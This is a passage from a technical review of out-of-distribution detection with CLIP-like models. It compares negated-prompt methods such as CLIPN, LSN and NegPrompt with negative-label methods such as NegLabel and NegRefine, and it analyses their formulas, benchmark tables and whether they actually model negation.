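The negative prompts separate the cat from the tiger here, which the positive prompts can't do. The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which doesn't require the maximum and the minimum to come from the same class. The positive prompts favour "cat" and the negative prompts rule out everything except "cow", yet the image scores as high as the real cat.

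In practice the probabilities are much closer together, because Nie and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 and $\bar{\tau}$ to 5 at test time. The approximation used earlier for MCM then gives

$$S_{\text{LSN}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left[(s_{\max} - s_{\text{avg}}) + \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{avg}} - \bar{s}_{\min}}{5}\right]$$

where the averages run over all classes. The first part is what MCM measures. The second is a fifth of the gap between the average negative cosine and the lowest one. The division by five compensates for training, where the temperature for the negative prompts was five times that for the positive ones (0.05 against 0.01).

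This score, like the loss, depends only on the gaps between matches. An image that matches "not cat", "not cow" and "not fish" equally well therefore gets the same score from the second part as an image that matches all three equally badly. All three prompts are true of a tiger, but an equally high match with each doesn't count as evidence in the second part that the image is unfamiliar. CLIPN avoids this problem by comparing each negated prompt with the positive prompt for the same class.

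### What LSN's negative prompts add

LSN can use positive prompts from CoOp or CoCoOp, a later version of CoOp in which a small network adjusts the vectors for each image. On ImageNet-1K, with 64 labelled images per class, LSN with CoCoOp averaged an AUROC of 92.96% and an FPR95 of 30.22% over the four usual OOD sets. CoCoOp alone had an FPR95 of 38.63%. CLIPN did about equally well, with an AUROC of 93.10% and an FPR95 of 31.10%, without labelled images of the known classes.

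Nie and colleagues tested the parts of LSN separately on ImageNet-100, their subset with 100 classes, using 128 images per class.

| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSN with CoCoOp | 98.05% | 8.56% |
| Without the term that separates the negative prompts | 97.73% | 10.73% |
| Without learned positive prompts | 96.73% | 14.58% |
| Without negative prompts | 97.06% | 14.86% |
| Three positive prompts and no negative ones | 97.04% | 15.21% |

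The last row controls for the number of trained prompts. Three positive prompts did slightly worse than one, so LSN's gain seems to depend on the negative loss or the class-specific vectors, though the control doesn't separate these two. The gain was smaller with CoOp, where adding negative prompts lowered FPR95 from 13.58% to 10.49%.

LSN also did better than DualCoOp, an earlier method that learns a positive and a negative prompt for each class and compares the two directly, much as CLIPN does. On ImageNet-100 with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, LSN's FPR95 was 19.70% and DualCoOp's was 23.47%. But DualCoOp was designed for a different task, labelling photographs that contain several objects, so this result is weak evidence about which way of comparing prompts is better in principle.

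LSN takes twice as long as CoOp to train and to run. It also needs more images than most few-shot methods. Nie and colleagues tried 4, 16, 64 and 128 images per class and found that the negative prompts did poorly with few images but improved faster than the positive ones as the number grew.

### NegPrompt's two stages

NegPrompt has far fewer trainable vectors than LSN because it learns two negative templates that all classes share. The templates work like "not a photo of a ...", and NegPrompt puts every class name into both. Each template has 16 trainable vectors, so there are 32 in total, regardless of the number of classes. For the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, the two templates produce 2,000 negative prompts.

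Li and colleagues first run CoOp for 100 epochs on 16 labelled images per class to learn a positive template. They then freeze it, initialize the negative templates from it, and train only those for 10 epochs (15 according to the paper's appendix). The two negative templates presumably start slightly different, because all the losses would update exact copies identically and they would never separate.

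The score is the largest class probability, as in MCM, but the negative prompts compete in the same softmax:

$$S_{\text{NegPrompt}} = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau} + \sum_{l=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\bar{s}_{l,j}/\tau}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of negative templates and $\bar{s}_{l,j}$ is the image's cosine similarity with template $l$ for class $j$. This score resembles NegLabel's, but uses learned prompts instead of the names of other things. Unlike LSN's score, it depends on how strongly an image matches the negative prompts as a group, so a tiger image that matches all of them well gets a lower probability for "cat".

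The second stage uses three losses. Let $\mathbf{t}_j$ be the embedding of the positive prompt for class $j$, $\bar{\mathbf{t}}_{l,j}$ the embedding of negative template $l$ for that class, and $q_{l,j}$ the probability of that negative prompt given the image, computed with a softmax over only the negative prompts.

$$L_{\text{separation}} = -\frac{1}{RK}\sum_{l,j} \log q_{l,j}$$

$$L_{\text{distance}} = -\frac{1}{RK}\sum_{l,j} \cos(\bar{\mathbf{t}}_{l,j}, \mathbf{t}_j)$$

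$$L_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{KR(R-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{l \neq m} \cos(\bar{\mathbf{t}}_{l,j}, \bar{\mathbf{t}}_{m,j})$$

Li and colleagues intend the separation loss to push the negative prompts away from ID images. The distance loss keeps each negative prompt close to the positive prompt for the same class, so that it doesn't end up matching no images. The diversity loss pushes the two negative prompts for each class apart. The total loss is the separation loss plus 0.1 times the distance loss and 0.05 times the diversity loss.

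### The separation loss rewards equal similarity

The separation loss is lowest when the softmax is uniform, which happens when an image matches all the negative prompts equally, no matter how well it matches them. The loss therefore doesn't do what Li and colleagues say it does.

Three classes and two templates give six negative prompts. The next table uses the half-hidden cat and the tiger from the first section. Each image is assumed to have the same cosine similarity with all six prompts, and the temperature is 0.01.

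| Image | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with each negative prompt | Separation loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden cat, useful prompts | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 0.95 |
| Half-hidden cat, useless prompts | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| Tiger | 0.27 | 0.26 | not in training | 0.31 |

The first two rows have the lowest possible loss, log 6, but the detector accepts the cat in one and would almost certainly reject it in the other. The loss also rewards the prompts for matching a photo of a cat equally, although if they expressed negation, the photo should match "not cat" worse than "not cow".

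The distance loss doesn't solve this problem, because it pulls "not cat" towards "cat", which tends to raise its match with photos of cats. The starting point is more likely to help. The negative prompts begin the second stage as copies of the positive ones, so their cosines with the half-hidden cat are 0.25 for "cat", 0.20 for "cow" and 0.18 for "fish". The separation loss pushes down the prompts with an above-average share of the softmax and pushes up the others, and these pushes add up to zero. If the average cosine stayed at 0.21, all six negative prompts would end up there, while the positive "cat" prompt would stay at 0.25 because it is frozen. The cat's score would then be 0.89. The loss doesn't guarantee this outcome, since all classes share the templates and a change that suits one image affects every other.

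The distance loss may still help with the tiger by keeping the "not cat" prompt close to "cat", which gives a cat-like animal a chance of matching it. The separation loss alone could remove everything cat-like from the prompt, so that it fits a tiger no better than an unrelated object.

The experiments fit this account but don't prove it. NegPrompt's average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K rose from 23.01% to 27.06% without the distance loss, and to 26.53% without the diversity loss. Training the positive and negative prompts together in one stage raised it to 90.07% and lowered accuracy on the known classes from 72.1% to 62.8%. Because this version lacks both a finished positive prompt to start from and a frozen one to compete with, the result doesn't show which matters more. Li and colleagues also measured the similarities after normal training. On all four OOD sets, ID images matched the positive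 prompts best on average, and OOD images matched the negative prompts best.

### Headline results and unseen classes

NegPrompt's published results are clearly better than LSN's, with a quarter of the labelled images per class.

| Detector, ImageNet-1K | Labelled images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSN with CoCoOp | 64 per class | 92.96% | 30.22% |
| NegPrompt | 16 per class | 94.81% | 23.01% |
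| NegPrompt, images from 10% of classes | 16 per class for 100 classes | 93.76% | 25.86% |

Li and colleagues also report a better average than earlier detectors on harder tests that divide ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown groups.

The last row shows how well the negative templates transfer to classes that had no training images. The templates aren't tied to particular classes, so a user can insert a new name and get its negative prompts without further training. LSN would need images of the new class to learn that class's vectors. Li and colleagues trained NegPrompt on images from the first 100 ImageNet classes and then used all 1,000 names at test time. FPR95 rose by only about three points. Under the same restriction, FPR95 rose from 38.94% to 45.28% for CoOp and from 28.66% to 37.09% for LoCoOp. LoCoOp learns only positive prompts and uses background regions of the training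 photographs as stand-ins for OOD images.

The NegPrompt paper overstates the method's lead over CoOp. It lists CoOp's average FPR95 as 51.68% and claims an improvement of about 28 points, but its four CoOp figures average 38.94%, so the improvement is 16 points. Li and colleagues also used CLIP weights trained on LAION-2B but copied many of the other detectors' results, including those for MCM and LoCoOp, from other papers. Some of the lead may therefore come from using a different CLIP model.

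### A rerun with 16 images per class

In *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several of these methods again on the same ViT-B/16 model and got very different results. The table gives averages over the same four OOD sets, with ImageNet-1K as the known classes.

| Method | Negative prompts? | FPR95, 1 image per class | FPR95, 16 images per class | AUROC, 16 images per class |
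|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | no | 42.38% | 35.09% | 91.99% |
| LoCoOp | no | 34.94% | 29.47% | 93.10% |
| SCT | no | 31.09% | 26.47% | 93.37% |
| ID-like | yes | 34.72% | 32.12% | 92.14% |
| NegPrompt | yes | 62.08% | 37.34% | 90.57% |
| LSN with LoCoOp | yes | 51.47% | 39.58% | 91.53% |

Yu and colleagues propose SCT, a version of LoCoOp that relies less on background regions from photographs that are hard for the model to classify. The ID-like method randomly crops the training photographs and uses some of the crops as stand-in OOD images to train its negative prompts.

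With 16 images per class, both NegPrompt and LSN had a higher FPR95 than CoOp, which has no negative prompts. Adding LSN to LoCoOp raised FPR95 by ten percentage points. Having too few images is a likely reason for LSN's result, since Nie and colleagues found that its negative prompts need more. It doesn't explain NegPrompt's result, because Li and colleagues also trained NegPrompt on 16 images per class. The largest discrepancy is on iNaturalist, where Li and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 6.32% for NegPrompt and Yu and colleagues measured 37.79%. Mislabelled images can't explain this gap, because iNaturalist is the least contaminated of the four sets.

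The rerun has weaknesses too. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, SCT, and may not have tuned the others as carefully, although one of them, Bo Han, also co-wrote the LSN paper. They score SCT with GL-MCM, which adds a score for individual image regions to the usual MCM score. This lowered FPR95 for untrained CLIP from 42.61% to 35.06%. If they also used GL-MCM for CoOp and LoCoOp, it would explain part of those methods' lead. Even so, the rerun makes it hard to accept NegPrompt's 23.01% as a measure of what its negative prompts add.

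### Unseen classes from other datasets

Transfer looks weaker outside ImageNet. In *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took detectors trained on ImageNet and gave them new lists of known classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four datasets of closely related classes. The table shows FPR95, with MCM and NegLabel for comparison.

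| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Closely related classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, untrained | 14.28% | 54.54% | 68.72% | 45.85% |
| NegLabel, untrained | 12.15% | 54.05% | 41.28% | 35.83% |
| NegPrompt | 29.21% | 63.44% | 68.32% | 53.66% |
| LAPT | 17.26% | 57.11% | 46.91% | 40.43% |
| KR-NFT | 11.41% | 53.24% | 40.33% | 34.99% |

(The averages here come from the three columns; the paper prints 54.66% for NegPrompt.)

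NegPrompt did worse than untrained MCM on both CIFAR datasets and about the same on the closely related classes. This test changes both the class names and the kind of photograph, while the earlier transfer test changed only the class names. The templates may therefore have learned something about ImageNet photographs as well as negation. LAPT, which tunes prompts based on negative labels, also did worse than untrained NegLabel.

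Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and to the loss of what CLIP learned in its original training. Their own method, KR-NFT, leaves the prompts alone and adjusts the text embeddings after the encoder has produced them. It starts with the class names and 10,000 negative labels, chosen as in NegLabel, and transforms each embedding $\mathbf{c}$ into

$$\mathbf{c}' = \text{normalise}(\boldsymbol{\alpha} \odot \mathbf{c} + \boldsymbol{\beta})$$

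The vectors $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ scale and shift each coordinate separately. The class names share one pair of vectors, and the negative labels share another. A small network adjusts both pairs for each image.

KR-NFT trains on four labelled photographs per class. It makes 256 random crops of each photograph, uses the 32 that best match the class name as ID examples, and uses the 32 that match it worst as stand-ins for OOD images. One loss trains it to classify the ID crops correctly when the negative labels are also possible answers, and another pushes the OOD crops away from the class names. A third loss, $1 - \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{c}'$ averaged over all the texts, keeps the new embeddings close to CLIP's originals.

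KR-NFT takes much less computation than prompt learning because the training signal doesn't have to pass back through the text encoder. Training took 0.25 hours, compared with 1.6 hours for a version of negative prompt tuning that Zhu and colleagues ran for comparison. On ImageNet-1K, KR-NFT had an AUROC of 95.09% and an FPR95 of 22.79%. Without the loss that preserves CLIP's embeddings, FPR95 fell to 19.08%, but a large weight on that loss helped with unseen classes.

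KR-NFT builds on NegLabel, which already had an FPR95 of 25.40% on ImageNet-1K without any training. Training therefore improved FPR95 by less than three points there, and by less than one point on the unseen classes. Most of the ImageNet gain came from transforming the class names and the negative labels separately, since a single transformation for both gave an FPR95 of 25.09%. The word "negative" in the method's name refers to rival labels such as "teapot", and training uses no negated phrases such as "not a cat".

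### Negative prompts written by a language model

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns to explicit denials, but of a feature instead of a class. The method, PNPS, groups similar classes and asks a language model what distinguishes each class from the rest of its group. For a tiger grouped with wolves, bears, leopards and lions, one answer is striped fur. This gives a positive prompt, "a photo of a tiger, which has striped fur", and a negative prompt for each of the other classes, such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur".

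CLIP's encoders stay frozen, but two trainable matrices transform the text and image embeddings. One loss trains the model to match a photo of a wolf more closely with "a wolf, which has no striped fur" than with a tiger prompt that denies a wolf feature. Because the two prompts begin with different animals, the model can satisfy this loss by recognising the wolf and ignoring "no". Other losses make the prompts for each class differ from one another and separate "a tiger, which has striped fur" from "a wolf, which has no striped fur".

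A graph neural network, which passes information between connected items, then links the prompts with patches of the image. The network is trained to classify images into the known classes using the combined patches. At test time, it processes a new image's patches and computes an energy score, which combines the raw scores for all the classes into one number.

He and colleagues tested PNPS with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and four other datasets as OOD sets. PNPS averaged 93.80% AUROC with descriptions from GPT-4o, compared with 90.55% for NegPrompt and 88.76% for CLIPN. With descriptions from four other language models, its averages were between 92.06% and 92.73%. But on CIFAR-10, whose photographs most resemble those in CIFAR-100, PNPS and NegPrompt had nearly the same FPR95 (49.75% and 49.96%).

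PNPS's advantage over CLIPN doesn't seem to come from its negative prompts. When He and colleagues removed the graph network and scored images with the trained prompts alone, the results were slightly worse than CLIPN's. But removing the negative prompts from the full system hurt performance more than removing the positive ones. The negative prompts may therefore be useful for training the network without being good detectors themselves.

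### Other ways to supply the missing examples

Several related methods try to make up for the lack of OOD images in training. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, a 2025 survey, describes two of them. CATEX creates artificial outliers by random perturbation and uses them to train additional text descriptions. AdaNeg collects likely OOD images during testing and stores them in a memory bank, so that its negative examples fit the images the detector encounters.

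Work from 2026 continues to use negative labels, with or without training. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a training-free method that uses WordNet as a source of unlabelled text. *NegAS* (2026) applies learned prompts to object detection, which involves locating each object in a picture as well as naming it. A language model helps choose the negative labels. During training, an extra branch of the detector uses these labels to highlight background regions that might contain unknown objects, and the training signal from this branch updates the prompts. The finished detector drops the branch, so running it takes no extra computation, but keeps the embeddings of the negative labels to calculate its OOD score.

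## Do these detectors reject images because they understand negation?

They probably don't, and rejecting images doesn't require understanding negation. Someone who understands "not a cat" works out its meaning from "not" and "cat", and can do the same with any other noun. A detector only needs a score for each class that tends to be higher for images of other things than for images of that class. CLIPN, LSN and NegPrompt all get this score from training, which can produce it without giving the word "not" any role.

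The arguments below about CLIPN's constant "no", its opposite vectors and NegPrompt's shared templates are inferences from the published formulas and results. The original papers don't contain these arguments or direct tests of them.

### A word that never changes

CLIPN's second text encoder receives only negated text, both in training and in use, so the negation can't help it tell one input from another. Only the rest of the caption varies, and the encoder is trained on which image that caption came from.

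The second encoder would learn to treat "with" as a denial if someone replaced "a photo without" by "a photo with" in all of its texts and kept the losses the same. The losses would still train it to match "a photo with a dog on the grass" poorly to its own image and well to all the others. Training would start from a slightly worse position, because "without" already shifts CLIP's embeddings a little, but there are about 15,000 updates in which to make up the difference.

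In effect, CLIPN replaces the word "not" with a choice of encoder. The second encoder can turn any class name into a vector for rejecting that class. But CLIPN always negates the whole caption, so training never requires this encoder to work out which part of a sentence the negation applies to, as in "a dog but no cat".

Wang and colleagues tested whether CLIPN matches negated text correctly. They compared the dog photographs in CIFAR-10 with plain and negated texts for "dog" and "cat". With unmodified CLIP, the four sets of cosine similarities overlapped. With CLIPN, the match with plain "dog" was clearly higher. They also write that the match with "no cat" was lower, but this is the opposite of what they wanted and is probably a slip in the writing. The test can't show whether the negating word matters, because both negated texts went through the second encoder. A better test would give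 that encoder "a photo of a dog" and check whether it still produced a vector for rejecting dogs.

### What opposite vectors would do

One of CLIPN's two losses pushes each caption's embedding and its negation towards opposite directions. If it succeeded completely, the negated vector for class $j$ would be the class vector multiplied by −1. An image's cosines would then satisfy $s^{\text{no}}_j = -s_j$, so $\delta_j = -2s_j$ and

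$$p^{\text{no}}_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2s_j/\tau}}$$

The probability that the negated prompt fits better would depend only on the ordinary similarity. The competing-to-win rule scores an image by $1 - p^{\text{no}}_c$ for the best-matching class $c$, which would become

$$1 - p^{\text{no}}_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2s_{\max}/\tau}}$$

This rises with $s_{\max}$, so it ranks images exactly as MaxLogit does and has the same AUROC and FPR95. The agreeing-to-differ score would also depend only on the ordinary similarities. The threshold-free version of competing-to-win would accept any image with a positive $s_{\max}$, which with CLIP is nearly every image, including the teapot.

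The real CLIPN isn't at this extreme, since competing-to-win had an FPR95 about 14 points lower than MaxLogit's on the usual four OOD sets. The second encoder must therefore add some information, but that information needn't be about negation. Suppose the negated prompts' cosines with image $i$ have the form

$$s^{\text{no}}_{ij} = b_i - \beta s_{ij}$$

where $b_i$ depends on the image but not on the class, and $\beta$ is zero or a positive constant. The detector then accepts the image when

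$$s_{\max} \geq \frac{b_i}{1 + \beta}$$

This is MaxLogit with a different threshold for each image. In the earlier example, no fixed threshold could accept the half-hidden cat at 0.25 and reject the tiger at 0.27. A threshold of 0.28 for clear photographs and 0.23 for obscured ones would do both. An encoder could learn such thresholds from how well different kinds of photograph usually match their captions, without learning how cats differ from tigers.

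MCM already does something similar, because it compares the highest cosine with the image's average over all classes. Nie and colleagues likewise describe the negative prompts of DualCoOp, an earlier method, as a threshold for the positive ones. Swapping CLIPN's negated prompts between classes would help show how much of its gain comes from such a baseline. If "no cow" worked almost as well as "no cat" for checking a possible cat, the class named in the prompt would matter little.

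### Replacing the words and removing the names

Wang and colleagues compared handwritten phrases such as "a photo without" with 16 learned vectors that replace them. The table gives AUROC on the usual four datasets.

| Decision rule | Negation | iNaturalist | SUN | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing-to-win | handwritten | 84.05 | 82.53 | 77.62 | 79.99 | 81.05 |
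| Competing-to-win | learned | 90.88 | 89.38 | 78.28 | 86.85 | 86.35 |
| Agreeing-to-differ | handwritten | 92.75 | 91.55 | 92.15 | 89.65 | 91.53 |
| Agreeing-to-differ | learned | 95.27 | 93.93 | 90.93 | 92.28 | 93.10 |

With agreeing-to-differ, the better rule, the learned vectors did better on three of the four sets and about a point worse on Textures. With competing-to-win, they did better on all four. CLIPN therefore doesn't need English negation words. This fits the constant-"no" argument but doesn't prove it, because the learned vectors might have come to resemble "no".

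Nie and colleagues tested LSN's positive and negative prompts separately on ImageNet-100, with and without class names, and with either one prompt for all classes or separate prompts for each.

| Prompts | Learned vectors | Class name included | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | shared | yes | 97.06% | 14.86% |
| Positive | separate for each class | yes | 96.89% | 16.61% |
| Positive | separate for each class | no | 96.12% | 23.22% |
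| Negative | separate for each class | yes | 95.47% | 21.94% |
| Negative | separate for each class | no | 95.43% | 22.48% |
| Negative | shared | yes | 82.27% | 81.27% |

Removing the class names raised FPR95 by 6.6 points for the positive prompts but by only half a point for the negative ones. LSN's "not cat" prompt can therefore work without the word "cat", so it can't be the result of applying "not" to "cat". The prompt is a direction in CLIP's embedding space, learned from photographs of cats and other known classes much as an ordinary image classifier is.

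The shared negative prompt is the version most like the word "not", because the same vectors precede every class name. It accepted 81% of the OOD images, while untrained MCM accepted 33%. A lack of data probably doesn't explain this result, because Nie and colleagues used 128 labelled images per class.

### Templates that work for new names

NegPrompt provides the best evidence for a general operation on class names. Li and colleagues trained two shared templates on images from the first 100 ImageNet classes, and the templates worked almost as well with all 1,000 names. Those 100 classes are all animals, but the templates also worked for objects such as teapots and lorries. Vectors that had only memorised what particular animals are not could not have transferred to these objects.

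This is compatible with the failure of LSN's shared prompt, because the two methods train their prompts to do different things. LSN's loss requires a photograph of a cat to match the negative prompt for "cat" less well than the one for "cow". With a shared template, the text encoder would have to reverse the effect of whatever class name came next. Unmodified CLIP fails to do this after "not", and the LSN result suggests that learned vectors can't easily make it do so either. With separate vectors for each class, training can override the effect of the name instead of reversing it.

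NegPrompt doesn't need a reversal. Its separation loss is lowest when an image matches all the negative prompts equally, so a template can succeed by weakening the name that follows it. If the name had no effect at all, every negative prompt would have the same cosine $b_i$ with image $i$. With $R$ templates and $K$ classes, NegPrompt's score would be

$$S_{\text{NegPrompt}} = \frac{e^{s_{\max}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau} + RK\,e^{b_i/\tau}}$$

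The negative prompts would again supply a baseline for each image, against which the positive prompts are compared. Weakening a name can carry over to new names, but it isn't negation. The same template would be useless to LSN, whose score compares the negative prompts only with one another and so carries no information when they all match equally.

The class names in NegPrompt's negative prompts probably keep some of their effect, because another of its losses holds each negative prompt near the positive prompt for the same class. Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings for TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and describe the negative prompts as a fence around the ID images, with OOD images scattered among them. Either weakened names or real negation could produce this pattern. Checking whether a photograph of a cat matches the negative prompt for "cat" worse than the one for "cow"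 would help separate the two, but Li and colleagues report only the average of each image's highest match with the positive and negative prompts.

The transfer also has limits. On a harder test with 30 breeds of hunting dog as the known classes and other four-legged animals as OOD, NegPrompt's FPR95 rose from 7.60% to 19.89% when it was trained on images from only a tenth of the breeds. The templates did worse than untrained MCM when Zhu and colleagues moved them from ImageNet to CIFAR, as the previous section described.

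### Comparisons on the same CLIP weights

The measured gain from negative prompts depends on what these detectors are compared with. CLIPN's FPR95 is 11.64 points lower than MCM's, but this isn't a fair measure of the gain, because Wang and colleagues copied MCM's scores from the earlier paper but ran CLIPN on weights trained on LAION-2B.

The copied scores almost certainly came from OpenAI's weights, though their paper doesn't name the weights. When Ansari and colleagues ran MCM on OpenAI's CLIP, they got an FPR95 of 32.20% on iNaturalist, close to the copied 30.91%.

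Changing the weights can affect results more than changing the detector. Wang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.80% with their weights for the energy score, which needs no training. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* lists 82.21% for the same score, four OOD sets and ViT-B/16 architecture. Different temperatures or prompts may explain some of this 27-point gap, but the gap is more than twice CLIPN's lead over MCM. Nobody can tell how much of that lead comes from negated prompts without running MCM on CLIPN's weights.

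Wang and colleagues compared CLIPN with MaxLogit on the same weights. With agreeing-to-differ, CLIPN's FPR95 was more than 20 points lower than MaxLogit's for both model sizes. The second encoder is therefore useful on these datasets, whether or not it understands negation.

LSN has better controls because Nie and colleagues compared the same model with and without negative prompts. Besides the ImageNet tests described earlier, they ran five tests in which both the known and unknown classes came from collections of small images. They averaged each result over five ways of choosing the classes, except in the test with 50 animal classes, which used only one.

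| Test | CoCoOp, FPR95 | CoCoOp with LSN, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.16% | 27.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.38% | 51.27% |
| CIFAR-10 objects against 10 CIFAR-100 animals | 11.69% | 5.92% |
| CIFAR-10 objects against 50 CIFAR-100 animals | 20.57% | 7.65% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.56% | 56.83% |

Adding negative prompts helped every time. It also helped with BLIP, a different image-text model, where FPR95 fell from 39.33% to 32.29%. This is good evidence that separately trained negative directions improve detection when there are plenty of labelled images, but the benefit disappeared in Yu and colleagues' rerun with 16 images per class. The test without class names shows that the benefit doesn't depend on negating a name.

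### Four hard splits of ImageNet

Li and colleagues also split ImageNet's classes into known and unknown groups in four ways and tested several detectors on each split. They seem to have run all the methods themselves, on the same LAION-2B weights, which makes this comparison fairer than the one on the usual four sets. The cells for each split give FPR95.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | MCM | MaxLogit | CLIPN | NegPrompt |
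|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 dog classes | 166 non-animal classes | 9.17% | 0.49% | 2.07% | 0.62% |
| 30 hunting dog classes | 55 other four-legged animals | 56.40% | 8.69% | 10.55% | 7.60% |
| 151 common classes | 164 other common classes | 33.05% | 34.34% | 36.85% | 22.89% |
| First 100 classes | Remaining 900 classes | 4.73% | 2.66% | 4.68% | 1.60% |
| Average FPR95 | | 25.83% | 11.55% | 13.53% | 8.18% |
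| Average AUROC | | 93.77% | 97.06% | 96.50% | 97.96% |

CLIPN does much better than MCM on these tests, with an average FPR95 about 12 points lower. But MaxLogit beats CLIPN on every split, and on AUROC as well, without extra training, a second encoder or negated text. All of CLIPN's apparent gain on these tests therefore comes from comparing it with a weak baseline.

MCM does badly with the hunting dogs because a photograph of one breed also matches the other 29 fairly well, which is the objection Hendrycks and colleagues raised against softmax. MaxLogit doesn't have this problem, but it does much worse on the usual test, where an unfamiliar image has many more chances to match one of the 1,000 varied class names by accident. Neither score is a good enough baseline for every test, so a claim about negation should hold up in comparison with both.

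NegPrompt beats MaxLogit by only 3.4 points of FPR95 on average, and most of that comes from the split between common classes. On the split between dogs and non-animals, MaxLogit is slightly better. NegPrompt also uses 16 labelled images per class, while MaxLogit uses none. CoOp uses the same labelled images without negative prompts, but its average FPR95 of 24.14% may overstate the benefit of negative prompts, because Li and colleagues apparently scored it with MCM's formula, which did badly on these splits even without training. The right control would be CoOp's prompts scored with MaxLogit, which the paper doesn't include.

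### Rejecting an image by naming something else

The main alternative to negation is to use negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. NegLabel compares an image with both these names and the names of the known classes. Later methods choose the negative labels more carefully. CSP, for example, combines adjectives with general nouns such as "creature" and "item" to describe unfamiliar things more broadly.

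NegRefine, by Ansari and colleagues, starts with CSP's labels and uses a language model to remove names that could cause the detector to reject in-distribution images. About a fifth of the labels were proper nouns. "Costa Rica", for example, matched an ImageNet photograph of a beach better than "beach" did. Another 307 were types of a known class, such as "tandoor" for a stove. NegRefine also handles images that match two labels. If "bee and tickseed sunflower" fits a photograph much better than "tickseed sunflower" alone, NegRefine treats the bee as evidence that the image is in-distribution.

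In 2025, Ansari and colleagues compared these methods with CLIPN and MCM on four OOD sets that contain few or no images of ImageNet classes. OpenImage-O has 17,632 manually checked photographs. NINCO has 5,879 images from 64 checked classes, and the set they call Clean has 2,715 verified images from 12 older collections. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent.

| OOD set | MCM | CLIPN | NegLabel | CSP | NegRefine |
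|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.59 / 32.20 | 96.20 / 19.11 | 99.49 / 1.91 | 99.60 / 1.54 | 99.57 / 1.47 |
| OpenImage-O | 92.00 / 41.03 | 92.22 / 30.36 | 93.74 / 28.62 | 94.09 / 28.94 | 95.00 / 23.85 |
| Clean | 83.24 / 57.79 | 87.31 / 41.56 | 86.79 / 41.22 | 88.32 / 38.75 | 90.65 / 33.18 |
| NINCO | 74.34 / 79.33 | 78.72 / 66.51 | 77.30 / 68.70 | 77.88 / 68.65 | 81.92 / 61.96 |
| Average | 86.04 / 52.59 | 88.61 / 39.39 | 89.33 / 35.11 | 89.97 / 34.47 | 91.79 / 30.12 |

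NegLabel's lead over CLIPN comes almost entirely from iNaturalist. On the other three sets, CLIPN's average FPR95 is 46.1% and NegLabel's is 46.2%. The iNaturalist set contains only plants, and WordNet, the source of the negative labels, has many plant names, so the correct name for an image is often among the negative labels. NegRefine's lead is broader, with an average of 39.7% on the same three sets. The comparison is probably still slightly biased for or against CLIPN, because Ansari and colleagues used the versions its developers released, which have different weights.

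CLIPN does relatively well when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. On NINCO, the hardest of the four sets, it beats both NegLabel and CSP, though only by about as much as its own results vary between training runs. He et al. found a clearer difference with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. CLIPN did better on CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs and related classes, with an FPR95 of 50.67% against NegLabel's 72.09%. NegLabel did better on photographs of house numbers, with 22.78% against CLIPN's 71.72%.

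A likely reason is that NegLabel discards names close to the known classes. The names it keeps include a good match for a house number, but it may have discarded the name of an animal that looks like a known one. CLIPN doesn't need a name for the unfamiliar object because it checks how well the image fits the known class.

Negative labels also work better when the model is better at recognizing images. Replacing ViT-B/16 with the larger ViT-L/14 lowered NegRefine's FPR95 on NINCO from 61.96% to 47.40%. But larger versions of CLIP have been little better at understanding negation.

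### Where negation-based detectors stand in 2026

Detectors that use negative labels now have the best published results on the usual four datasets. The figures below come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* and are shown with the images of known classes that each detector uses. The scores for CLIPN, LSN and NegPrompt match those in their original papers.

| Detector | How it rejects | Images used | AUROC | FPR95 |
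|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPN | negated prompts | none from the known classes | 93.10% | 31.10% |
| LSN | learned negative prompts | 64 per class | 92.96% | 30.22% |
| NegPrompt | learned negative prompts | 16 per class | 94.81% | 23.01% |
| NegLabel | negative labels | none | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| CSP | negative labels | none | 95.76% | 17.51% |
| AdaNeg | negative labels and stored test images | test images | 96.66% | 18.92% |
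| InterNeg | negative labels and vectors made from test images | 16 per class and test images | 97.43% | 14.04% |

CSP beats all three negation-based detectors without using any labelled images. Of the three, only NegPrompt beats NegLabel, and the rerun by Yu and colleagues casts doubt on NegPrompt's score.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* introduces the detector InterNeg and lists it among the methods that need no training, but InterNeg uses labelled images to choose its negative labels. During testing, it also turns images it confidently rejects into additional text vectors. InterNeg's way of choosing labels lowered NegLabel's FPR95 only from 25.40% to 24.12%, so most of InterNeg's lead comes from adapting to the test images. A detector that has to judge each image separately couldn't adapt this way.

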